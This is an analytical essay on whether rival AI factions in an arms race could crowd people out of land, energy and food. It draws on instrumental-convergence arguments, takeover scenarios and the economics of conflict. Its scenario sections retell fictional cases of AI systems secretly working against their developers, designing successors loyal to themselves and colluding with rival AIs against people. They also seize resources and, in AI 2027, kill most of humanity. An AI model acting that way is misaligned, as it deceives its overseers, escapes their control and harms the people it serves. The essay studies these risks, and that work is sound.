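# Could an arms race between AI systems leave people short of land, energy and food?

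## What is being claimed, and what must be true for it to happen?

An arms race is a contest in which rivals keep adding to their military strength because the others keep adding to theirs. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union later raced to build nuclear missiles. A similar race could start between artificial intelligence (AI) systems if several of them became powerful, independent and at odds with one another. One worry is that, as a side effect, people could no longer get what they need to live, because each AI system might use more and more land, energy, minerals and factories to build weapons, computers and further industry to keep up with the others.

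In this scenario, AI systems leave people short of food without wishing them harm. For example, an AI system buys or seizes a wheat field outside a town and covers it with solar panels because a rival has just done the same two valleys over, and the town runs short of bread.

### How shortage differs from attack and from crossfire

The worry about shortages is easily confused with two others: that AI systems would attack people, for example to keep them away from the off switch, and that people would be caught in the crossfire when AI systems fired at each other. A real war between AI systems might cause all three harms at once, but each worry depends on different arguments and evidence. An attack requires an attacker with something to gain from hurting people, and crossfire requires a shooting war. Shortages require neither, and could begin during an arms race that never led to fighting.

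In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things in the world. Land, money and machines give their owner power to do things, and one party can gain that power without anyone else losing it. For example, a new mining technique may leave everybody with more metal. The gain comes at other people's expense when the owner steals the resource or when the stocks within easy reach are limited. Bales calls it "incapacitation" when people lose the ability to get food and shelter and to build decent lives. An AI system could incapacitate people without giving them any orders.

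The case for expecting an attack also depends on AI capabilities falling within a certain range, while the case for shortage does not. An AI system has a reason to subdue people only if they threaten it or if their labour is worth having. A weak system could not subdue them, and an extremely strong one might have nothing to fear from them and no use for their work. Bales points out that the case for an attack therefore requires capabilities in a "Goldilocks zone" between those extremes. If anything, people are more vulnerable to shortage when AI systems find them useless, because no system then has a selfish reason to keep them fed.

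### The ideas inside the claim

An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together, compete with other such groups and decide for themselves how to use the resources they control, such as mines and power stations. A faction might be a single system or ten thousand copies of one.

A faction could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers, or people in general, would not endorse. For example, a delivery app meant to bring hot meals quickly might learn to mark orders as delivered before the driver arrives. An indifferent faction neither values nor opposes people's welfare. A motorist who drives across the country on a summer night is similarly indifferent to the hundreds of insects the car kills. The claim about shortages depends on a faction being indifferent or close to it. Misalignment is one way that could happen, but a faction that faithfully served one country's general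 staff could be just as indifferent to everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described an extreme form of AI indifference when he wrote, in a line Bales quotes, that people are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". A shortage requires much less, since the system only needs a use for farmland, not for people's bodies.

Many discussions assume that the AI systems are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including farming and fighting. Chess programs that beat every grandmaster are not superintelligent, because they are better only at chess. The claim doesn't strictly require superintelligence, though superintelligent factions could build faster and would be harder for people to stop.

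Mobilization means moving labour, materials and factories from ordinary uses to a contest with a rival, as when a car plant switches to making tanks. It affects everybody else through crowding out, in which one use of a resource leaves less of it for other uses or makes it more expensive. For example, when a big concert fills a city's hotels, other travellers may pay double for a room. Most crowding out is annoying but survivable. It becomes deadly when it pushes people below subsistence level, the least income or supply on which a person or a machine can keep going. A family whose wages just cover rice, rent and fuel lives at that level and could not cope if the price of rice doubled. A machine's subsistence level is the electricity and spare parts it needs to keep running.

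### Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

An AI system that was indifferent to people and had no use for anything of theirs would not harm them. So the worry is justified only if there is some reason to expect AI systems to seek large amounts of land and energy.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and to protect and improve themselves. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a system with a harmless goal could still do harm. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument the form most people now discuss. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system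 might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The computation requires chips and electricity, which in turn require mines, factories and land. Each additional data centre yields more digits, and the goal includes no point at which to stop. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems, uses the same example and concludes that the system would have reason both to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate potential threats. The system needs no greed or any other feeling to behave this way, which is why Bostrom thought Omohundro's word "drive" unhelpful.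 Filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of aims, but hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

The example works because the goal has no upper limit. Bales compares a trading system that exists to make as much money as possible with one that exists to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The second system needs almost no resources. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will end up with open-ended goals. A footnote in the same paper adds that a great many systems with modest needs could together strip an area of resources, as locusts do.

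Philosophers have also tried to state the thesis precisely enough to prove it, with mixed results. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite number of outcomes. From each position, the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so Tarsney draws its preferences at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first.

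Free resources fit that pattern well. Whoever owns a spare ton of steel can always leave it in the yard, so owning it closes off nothing. But steel is seldom free. Once getting it costs effort, or risk, or some other opportunity, the richer position no longer contains everything the poorer one did, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the random agent's choices. The proof rests on a pair of options, which are easiest to follow with ten possible outcomes:

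- Option A lets the agent strike out one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances.
- Option B lets the agent raise one outcome to a chance of 3 in 12 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12.

An agent that is content with any outcome except one disaster prefers A, which rules the disaster out, over B, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1 in 9 under A. Which option gives an agent more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, and by assumption nobody knows that.

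Other philosophers are more sceptical still. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and finds that rationality favours some choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve the agent's present desires, but does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the informal defences of the thesis nor the theorems establish it in the strong form that arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI require. One such theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, concerns resources directly. But as Tarsney notes, it assumes a world of separate regions with particular rules for how resources at one step generate resources at the next, so it offers limited support for a claim about agents and situations in general.

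This leaves a fairly modest claim, that most goals give an AI system some reason to acquire resources when they are easy to get. For people to go hungry, the system would need a reason strong enough to keep acquiring resources after the easy ones had run out.

### What a rival adds

A rival might supply that reason. Suppose an AI system has a modest goal, to keep one archive of weather records safe for a century. Left alone, it needs a shed, some disks and a little power. But if a nearby competitor could use the shed, how much the system needs in order to be safe depends on how much the competitor has. If the competitor doubles its forces, the system may have to double its own, and its goal sets no limit to this. Rivalry can therefore make a system with a modest goal need as many resources as the pi system. This step matters most to the claim about shortage, because it removes the need to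 assume that AI systems will have limitless ambitions.

A faction may also have a reason to take a mine just to keep it from a rival, even if it has no use for the ore, because a rival holding the mine could be worse for it than nobody holding it. Tarsney argues more generally that power has to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, because each can get the outcome it wants only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

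However, rivals also make seizing resources more dangerous. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In a crowded world, where a bid for power carries great risks and rules out other options, it may predict relatively little. Bales adds that nations often gain more from trade with each other than from war, and that in a world of several AI powers people might ally with some against the rest. I think these points apply mainly to open seizure. A faction that buys farmland, or builds on land it already holds, gains strength with far less of that risk. Still, they show that we cannot work out how much a faction would put into a race from general reasoning about goals, because that depends on what it would gain from an extra unit of arms or industry.

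### Four conditions

For people to go short in the way the claim describes, four things have to be true together:

1. Several AI factions command resources of their own.
2. Rivalry rewards turning those resources into power.
3. The resources are ones people need.
4. Nobody able to protect people's share does so.

AI systems could form rival factions only if people lost control of the mines, power stations and bank accounts those systems work with. An arms race would also require that no single system won outright at the start. People might fare badly under a single winner, but competition would not be the cause.

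A faction competing with rivals gains from building more arms or industry only while the improvement in its position outweighs the resources used. If a small defender can hold off a large attacker, or if rivals can make a deal and check that the others keep it, a faction does better to stop early.

Whether the arms race reduces the supply of things people need depends partly on geography and technology. Solar panels in an empty desert, for example, don't reduce anyone's food supply. Bales describes an outcome in which AI systems run a civilization across the Milky Way while people keep most of Earth's resources. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled a race to colonize space in which the competition itself uses up resources.

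Protection could come from a government, from AI systems that care about people, or from people's own weapons. Bales suggests that if humans kept sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first strike, even purely self-interested AI systems might decide that Earth's resources were not worth fighting for.

These conditions affect one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate a separate probability for each and multiply them. A fierce race makes factions more likely to turn to farmland once the easier sites are full. It also makes sparing farmland a bigger sacrifice, because a faction that does so gives up strength that its rival may keep. A strong enough protector could instead weaken the race by putting farmland out of reach, which would make competing for it pointless.

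### Where AI stands in late 2026

No AI faction exists today. Companies and governments own the chips, pay for the electricity and decide which systems run. But public models are rapidly improving at the capabilities that matter for AI research, and these capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR originally found that the length of task the best models can complete, measured by how long people take to do it, was doubling every four months. The November update finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models' judgment lags behind. When AI models designed evaluations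 for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

Even an AI system skilled at long tasks would control a power station only if people handed over control or lost it. Bales counts voluntary handover among the claims that the case for expecting an AI takeover relies on. "Production Web", a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about companies that automate their own management, also begins with voluntary handover.

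## How do existing scenarios get from competing AI systems to people going without?

Several writers have described how people might lose their food, land or lives in a world of competing AI systems. Their accounts are stories or chains of argument, so readers can use them to check where the reasoning about shortage is consistent and where it is missing a step, but not to estimate how likely shortage is.

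### The Production Web

Critch tells the story of the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software companies selling a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, including settling quarrels between staff. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt it. People still make the decisions at this stage, and each decision is sensible. For example, a furniture maker can't take a week to answer an order if its competitor takes a minute.

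The most automated firms then start to deal mainly with each other. Builders, property companies, power suppliers and makers of materials form a network that can produce almost anything and needs nothing from outside. Software and robots replace the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The firms stop using ordinary banks because they are slow. Without bank records, regulators can't work out what the firms are doing. The firms are also hard to sue, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap and plentiful goods.

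During this period of plenty, people lose the power to object and do not notice. By the time they agree that the firms' objectives are bad for them, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can switch them off. The firms no longer have to please people and do less and less for them. Eventually arable land, drinking water and oxygen run out, because the machines do not need them.

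Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and the others must follow or fall behind. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that keeps going when disturbed and doesn't depend on who carries out which step. For example, if one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the Production Web, the pressure to produce faster keeps the process going. Closing one company would not remove that pressure, since a competitor would take its place.

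A reviewer of the post thought the economy in Critch's story was too efficient, since big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. I find the last step, where the resources people need run out, even weaker. Every version of the story ends with the same sentence about it, and Critch doesn't explain what the firms do with the land and water or why oxygen would run low.

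### Two faster stories

Critch's post also includes much faster stories. In "Flash War", two countries each build an AI system that monitors the other's weapons and strikes back automatically if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help, because the faulty system gives them false information and they have standing orders to retaliate. The victims die in crossfire, so the story is of little use for understanding shortages.

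The other fast story comes much closer. A company releases free software for building decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are programs that make deals and earn money without human managers. Within five months, DAOs have deals with almost every major company. One DAO buys control of real estate companies, then builds free solar-powered houses and robot-run farms that feed people for free. Homeowners who might have demanded regulation receive free cars and yachts.

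At the start of the second year, the nuclear powers agree to give up their weapons, in some cases after armed drones have visited their leaders. That removes the kind of deterrent that Bales thinks might persuade AI systems to leave Earth's resources alone. Three DAOs then begin covering the planet with self-replicating factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until its resources run out. To avoid a fight, the DAOs divide the Earth into sectors, and each fortifies its own as fast as it can in case of a later war. Land, water and oxygen run out as before. Critch doesn't mention what becomes of the free farms, but by then the DAOs no longer need the goodwill the farms had earned them.

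### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with dated events and two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs in autumn 2027 that its best AI model is secretly working against it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model, which goes on to design a successor loyal to itself. People therefore make the most important decision in the story, out of fear of a rival. December 2027 is probably the last month when they have any real chance of keeping control.

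In 2028 the successor convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI system makes the same case in Beijing about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI systems plan new factories and the usual rules don't apply. The factories make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with mobilization in the Second World War, though they expect it to go faster. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Nobody is going without yet, and many people who have lost their jobs elsewhere move to the zones for the high pay.

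The two AI systems have meanwhile agreed to support each other's interests against people. In 2029 they propose a peace deal that replaces them both with a single new system. The new system has no rival, but its robots keep spreading through more zones and much of the ocean, and then, with official permission, into areas where people live. People enjoy a luxurious basic income while factories and solar panels go up around them. After about three months the system finds people too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

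Nobody starves in *AI 2027*, but the scenario does support part of the claim that an arms race could cause shortages, since competing governments might give AI systems land, factories and freedom from regulation that they would otherwise refuse. However, the machine industry takes people's land only after the rivalry has ended, which suggests that it didn't need a rival to keep growing. *AI 2027* has a note, added in November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

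### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which no AI system has to plot anything. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because firms and states need their work. For over a century, about 60% of America's national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of output. A café sells coffee because its customers have wages. If AI systems did the customers' jobs, the wages would stop, and firms would have less reason to produce what those customers want.

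States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, and soldiers and police can refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies and kept order with machines could do without its people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and states to rely less on people, because firms that insist on human oversight would lose out to firms that don't, and states that rely on people for defence or planning would lose ground to other states.

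In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks. In the severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is producing more than ever. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz raised this possibility in 2018. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that only people need, which could leave someone unable to afford heating despite having plenty of entertainment.

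Thousands of boards and ministries make the decisions in this scenario, each for a good local reason, so people gradually lose the power to object. Strikes stop working once nobody needs the strikers' labour, and protests once automated security forces can predict and prevent them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary for people choosing careers, gives the example of a company board that rejects its AI systems' advice and sees its share price plummet. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would help, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

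I find the argument about lost leverage stronger than the argument about lost food. Kulveit and colleagues can point to real institutions that improved because rulers needed educated workers and willing soldiers. But they don't estimate how much land or energy AI systems would use, or how far prices would rise. A critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since an AI system that shared people's aims might run things better than selfish and closed-minded people do.

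### The intelligence curse

Some governments already get most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. Economists call these rentier states, and many of them neglect their people because better schools wouldn't increase oil revenue. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect income from AI to have a stronger version of this effect because AI, unlike oil, wouldn't run out or need workers. Companies and governments would still want land, energy and computers, so a landlord might earn more than ever while a café chain lost its customers. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind states that didn't. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average rich country, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

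But rentier states treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per head. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whose figures Drago and Laine use, trace Oman's generosity to a credible threat of revolt. Norway, already a strong democracy when it found oil, also shared the wealth widely. Resource income seems to leave people poor mainly where rulers neither answer to voters nor fear an uprising. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove the fear of an uprising, which leaves democracy as the main protection.

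They also use an ancient example from MacInnes and colleagues to show how weapons can determine whose welfare counts. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. When iron made it possible to equip whole armies of ordinary men, power and wealth became more evenly spread. An army of robots would again let a ruler fight without the population's help.

### Would a company starve its own shareholders?

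Readers who commented on Critch's post argued that the AI systems in the Production Web must have stopped doing what their owners wanted, and that this failure would explain the disaster more than competition does. They reasoned that an AI chief executive that served its shareholders might compete fiercely and reinvest nearly everything, but would still hand over resources when the shareholders asked for them. If food were desperately short, it would work as hard on producing food as on building factories.

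Companies that spend money on people might lose out to companies that don't. One commenter argued that this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people's needs. The commenter estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of about a third. Either way, the owner would end up thousands of times richer.

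The story also has to explain why governments would fail to step in. A handful of them control most of the world's wealth and weapons. Honest AI advisers would be enough to warn these governments that disaster was coming, and the governments would have as strong a reason to prevent it as they have had to avoid nuclear war.

Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees and that competition weakens it. At first the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells it to check less often. The AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to strike a deal. Critch called this a failure of bargaining and admitted that the original story hadn't made that clear. The objectors answered that a system that keeps its board happy while drifting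 away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

Critch also suggested that the production sectors of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves could, because "make more" is easier to agree on than human values. The objectors doubted this, since an American factory that shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose business to it. Critch gave the example of two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less, but companies loyal to their shareholders could make that deal too.

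Critch eventually accepted that the scenario requires both AI systems that don't fully serve their owners and owners who can't agree to slow down. The objectors had shown that competition alone doesn't ruin people who own loyal AI systems, and Critch had shown why owners might knowingly put up with less loyal ones. The disagreement depends on how much a company would gain by skipping the meetings, and neither side had evidence of that. Critch's personal estimate in that exchange was at least a 10% chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch's personal estimate of the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI was 50%, with pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes.

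The objection also applies only to owners, which matters a great deal for the claim about shortage. A company that served its shareholders perfectly could still buy up farmland that other people depended on. The interviewer Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, why it wouldn't be enough for people to own all the AI systems and live on the profits. Duvenaud began by calling it a great idea to try to set up such protections. Somebody would have to set them up, though, because most people today own little or no share of any AI company.

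### Arms races and ordinary competition

Most of the competition in these scenarios is commercial. In the slower Production Web stories, firms compete for customers and deals. In *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse*, military rivalry gives states one more reason to automate, but people go short because of prices and neglect. *AI 2027* has a full arms race, but it ends before anyone loses their land. One of Critch's objectors thought competition would most obviously do harm through war, or through a race into space in which nobody's property was secure. The story of the factory-building DAOs is the only one in which AI systems arm against each other while people run short, and Critch mentions the arming in just one sentence.

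## How much of their resources would rivals put into the race?

None of these stories includes a calculation of what share of its land, energy and factories an AI faction would spend on arms. Economists have studied the same question for states, tribes and gangs. Their basic tool is the guns-and-butter model, in which "guns" means anything that helps a rival take things or keep them by force, and "butter" means anything a rival values for its own sake. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's 2007 survey of the field, *Economics of Conflict*, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published the first such model in 1954. Hardly anyone noticed it until Jack Hirshleifer and a few other economists took up the subject decades later.

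### The guns-and-butter model

Each rival starts with the same amount, R, of a general-purpose resource, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe as a mixture of labour and land. The rival turns g units into arms and uses the other R − g units to make butter. All the butter goes into one pot, and because there are no courts or police, the rivals divide it according to how well armed they are.

The rule for dividing it is a contest success function, a formula that turns each rival's arms into its share of the prize. In the most common version, rival i gets

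gᵢᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ + … + gₙᵐ)

where n is the number of rivals and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in arms pays off. Suppose one faction has twice the arms of its only competitor. It gets two-thirds of the pot if m is 1, four-fifths if m is 2, and only about 59% if m is ½.

The share can represent either a faction's chance of winning everything in a war or the portion it gets in a bargain made under the threat of war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that rivals who care only about their average result will arm just as much in either case. The model therefore also covers an arms race that never leads to war.

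A rival keeps adding arms until the last unit costs as much butter as it brings in. Call the rival's share p and the whole pot Y. One more unit of arms raises the share by mp(1 − p)/g, and the rival collects that increase on the entire pot. The same unit would otherwise have added one unit of butter to the pot, and the rival would have received p of it. So the rival stops where

mp(1 − p)Y/g = p, which simplifies to g = m(1 − p)Y.

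Two identical rivals get half the pot each, and the pot contains 2(R − g). Putting those values in gives g = m(R − g), and therefore

g = mR/(m + 1).

With n identical rivals, each gets 1/n of a pot of n(R − g). Then g = m(n − 1)(R − g), and the fraction of its resources that each rival spends on arms is

g/R = m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)).

In *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, Münster (2004) derives a more general formula for groups that fight each other while their members also fight among themselves. It reduces to this one when every group has a single member.

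The rivals gain nothing by arming equally, because each gets the same share it would have had if nobody were armed, but of a smaller total. Yet any rival that disarmed alone would lose its entire share. Even if they all disarmed together, they wouldn't stay disarmed, because the first to rearm even slightly could take everything.

### From two rivals to ten

With m equal to 1, two rivals spend half of their resources on arms and ten rivals spend nine-tenths. The share rises with the number of rivals because each can expect to keep less of what it produces. A rival can expect to keep about half of its output when there are two and about a tenth when there are ten, so arming starts to look better than producing.

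The formula gives these figures for the share of resources left over after arming:

| Number of rivals | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 53% | 18% | 10% |

Suppose that feeding people takes 15 of every 100 units. When m is 1, two rivals leave 50 units, which is plenty, and six leave nearly 17. Seven leave about 14 and ten leave only 10, so in those cases people would go hungry even if the rivals gave them everything that didn't go into arms.

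The model is only an illustration, since it contains no human population and the 15 units are invented. The butter belongs to the rivals, and people would eat only if a rival chose to feed them or needed their work. In the model, a rival can also turn any resource into arms at a constant rate. Real farmland is harder to convert, and a rival might run out of a rare metal long before it had any military use for its last field.

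The result also depends on what the rivals are competing for. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares rivals who fight over everything they produce with rivals who fight over a fixed prize, such as one mineral deposit. In a contest for a fixed prize, each newcomer makes the others spend less. If the prize is worth 100 units and m is 1, two rivals spend 25 each and ten spend 9 each. Their total spending rises from 50 to 90, but it never exceeds the value of the prize, however rich the rivals are, so arming takes over the whole economy only when the whole economy is at stake. Ten factions competing over an asteroid would not use up the Earth's resources to win it unless the asteroid were worth that much to them.

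Rivals that form alliances don't always put less into fighting. If ten rivals form two alliances but the members of each alliance fight over their share just as fiercely, the total put into fighting stays the same under Münster's formula. They save resources only if the members trust each other more than they trust outsiders. A faction of ten thousand copies of one AI system might manage that better than a human alliance, if the copies really had the same goals.

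Real factions would also start with unequal resources. Suppose one has 100 units and the other has 50, they are equally good at producing butter, and m is 1. Both spend 37.5 units on arms, which is three-eighths of the richer faction's resources and three-quarters of the poorer one's, and they end up with equal shares. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. The poorer side has more to gain from taking than from producing, so it spends a larger fraction of its resources on arms. If it has less than a third of its rival's resources, it puts everything into arms and lives on what it can take from the other side. This would be alarming if people were the poorer side, because they would still need to eat while they armed.

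### How much is open to seizure

So far the whole pot has been up for grabs. But most people go to bed at night without expecting to lose their house by morning, because laws, locks and borders protect it. Suppose that only a share s of what each rival produces is open to seizure and that the rival keeps the rest. With two rivals and m equal to 1, the fraction they spend on arms becomes

g/R = s/2.

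If 10% of output can be seized, each rival spends 5% of its resources on arms. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026), a study of what conflict costs economies, gets the same result from a slightly different model if fighting destroys nothing. If a war would destroy half of the contested income, rivals preparing to fight it would arm half as much, because there would be less to win.

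By the same reasoning, ten rivals would spend nine-tenths of s, the share of output open to seizure, on arms. If a fifth of output is open to seizure, they spend 18% of their resources on arms and leave 82%, far more than the 15 units people need in the example. In the model, ten rivals would cut into those 15 units and cause hunger only if more than about 94% of output were open to seizure.

Security works this well only if each rival keeps what it makes. Münster assumes instead that the rivals pool their secure output and divide it equally. With ten rivals and a fifth of output open to seizure, they then spend 64% of their resources on arms. Each rival has little reason to produce, because it would give away most of any extra unit it made even if nobody could steal anything. A truce that let each faction securely keep its own mines and power stations would therefore limit arms more than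 a promise to share them.

Rivals also arm more when the contested resource becomes more valuable. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a country in which two groups compete for insecure land that produces oil. When the country can trade, the groups' spending on arms rises in proportion to the world price of oil. There is some evidence for this from Colombia. Dube and Vargas, whom they cite, found that when oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. If machine industry made land and energy more expensive, factions could therefore spend more on fighting over them.

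### When a standoff can last

The formulas describe a single round with a fixed number of rivals. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked whether such a standoff could continue. He used "anarchy" to mean a situation in which no higher authority stops rivals from seizing and defending resources. His examples include international struggles for the globe's resources, gold miners fighting off claim jumpers, and male elephant seals fighting over mates. He argued that anarchy can be orderly, with each side dividing its effort between using what it has and fighting for more, but that it lasts only under two conditions.

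The first condition is low decisiveness, meaning that each extra unit of arms adds much less than the one before. Suppose two factions always spend the same fraction of their holdings on arms, and each round's winnings become the next round's holdings. If decisiveness (m) is 2, a faction that starts with a 10% lead has a 21% lead after one round and a 46% lead after two, and it eventually takes nearly everything. If m is ½, a 21% lead shrinks to 10% and then to about 5%. According to *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006), the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model comes abruptly once decisiveness passes a certain value above one.

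The second condition is that every rival's income stays above a viability minimum, which for a machine would be its subsistence level. In the simple model with m equal to 1, each of n rivals is left with 1/n of its original resources. If each rival needs a fifth of its original resources to keep its machines running, at most five rivals can survive. The ten-rival race that leaves people hungry could not last, because the rivals would start to fail too.

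If some factions failed, the rest would be under less pressure to spend on arms, but people might starve first. Hirshleifer thought a broken standoff could turn into a hierarchy, with somebody in charge, or into what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes what they find, as fish do in the open sea. Under a hierarchy, people's fate would depend on whoever was in charge. Amorphy could be worse for farmers, since they need to hold a field until harvest.

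Hausken later found that a standoff can last even when decisiveness is high if each rival is a group whose members are tempted to leave the fighting to others. AI factions might have less of this problem than human armies do, which would bring them closer to Hirshleifer's original model. Papazyan (2026), by contrast, models families of players who compete over generations and finds that in large societies, unchecked competition generally concentrates power in a few hands. If the same is true of AI factions, ten rivals may soon become three, and the bottom row of the table would describe only a temporary state.

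### Would a faction build factories first?

In the model, each rival has only two uses for its resources, but a faction could also invest in growth. Suppose its industry doubles every year. A unit put into factories today becomes eight units in three years, so a faction that expects no serious threat until then can have eight times as many arms by waiting. In the meantime, it should build only enough arms to stop a rival from seizing the factories. Actual spending on arms early in a race might therefore be well below the model's figures.

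This is less comforting than it sounds, because factories need land and energy too. A faction that builds them to prepare for a later contest, as happens in *AI 2027*, is still taking part in the race. The effect on food supplies depends on how much land and energy the factions use for arms and growth together, which the guns-and-butter model does not estimate.

However, resources that factions spend on fighting can't also go toward growth. Skaperdas and Vaidya review models in which spending on taking and guarding property slows growth, with losses that compound over time. They note that until about two centuries ago, much of what societies built was castles, moats, protective walls and siege machines. A world of AI factions that spent nine-tenths of their resources this way would be poor and heavily armed, and its industry would spread slowly. So a very fierce race might cover less farmland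 with new factories than a milder one.

### What if a faction wants no butter?

The rivals in the model limit the resources they put into arms because they also want butter, which for an AI faction would be whatever it ultimately wanted. Bostrom's pi-calculating system would limit its arms so that it could run more computers, but none of the resources it saved this way would go to feeding people. In the ten-rival example, people might get nothing from the 10 units left over.

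A faction that wanted only to outlast its rivals would put everything into the contest except what it needed to keep its machines running and its factories producing. Levine and Modica, in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, argue that conflict favours societies of roughly this type. In their account, the societies that spread in the long run are those with the most "free resources", rather than the most people or the happiest people. Free resources are the output left over after covering subsistence, the incentives that keep people producing, and other claims such as welfare payments.

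Feeding people would be necessary only while factions needed human workers. After that, a rival that provided no food would have more resources for arms. This is the strongest argument from the economics of conflict that people could face shortages. But Levine and Modica describe a long-run tendency. A faction with a large lead or secure borders could feed people for a very long time before doing so put it in danger.

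### Formulas that allow peace

The conclusion that rivals always arm depends on the shape of the contest success function. In the usual version only the ratio of arms matters, so one rifle against none is as good as a million against none. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this was a serious flaw, because in the real world rivals sometimes live in peace and sometimes surrender without a fight. He proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides' arms:

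share of rival 1 = 1/(1 + e^(k(g₂ − g₁)))

Here k represents decisiveness. An unarmed side still has some chance, since even an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off.

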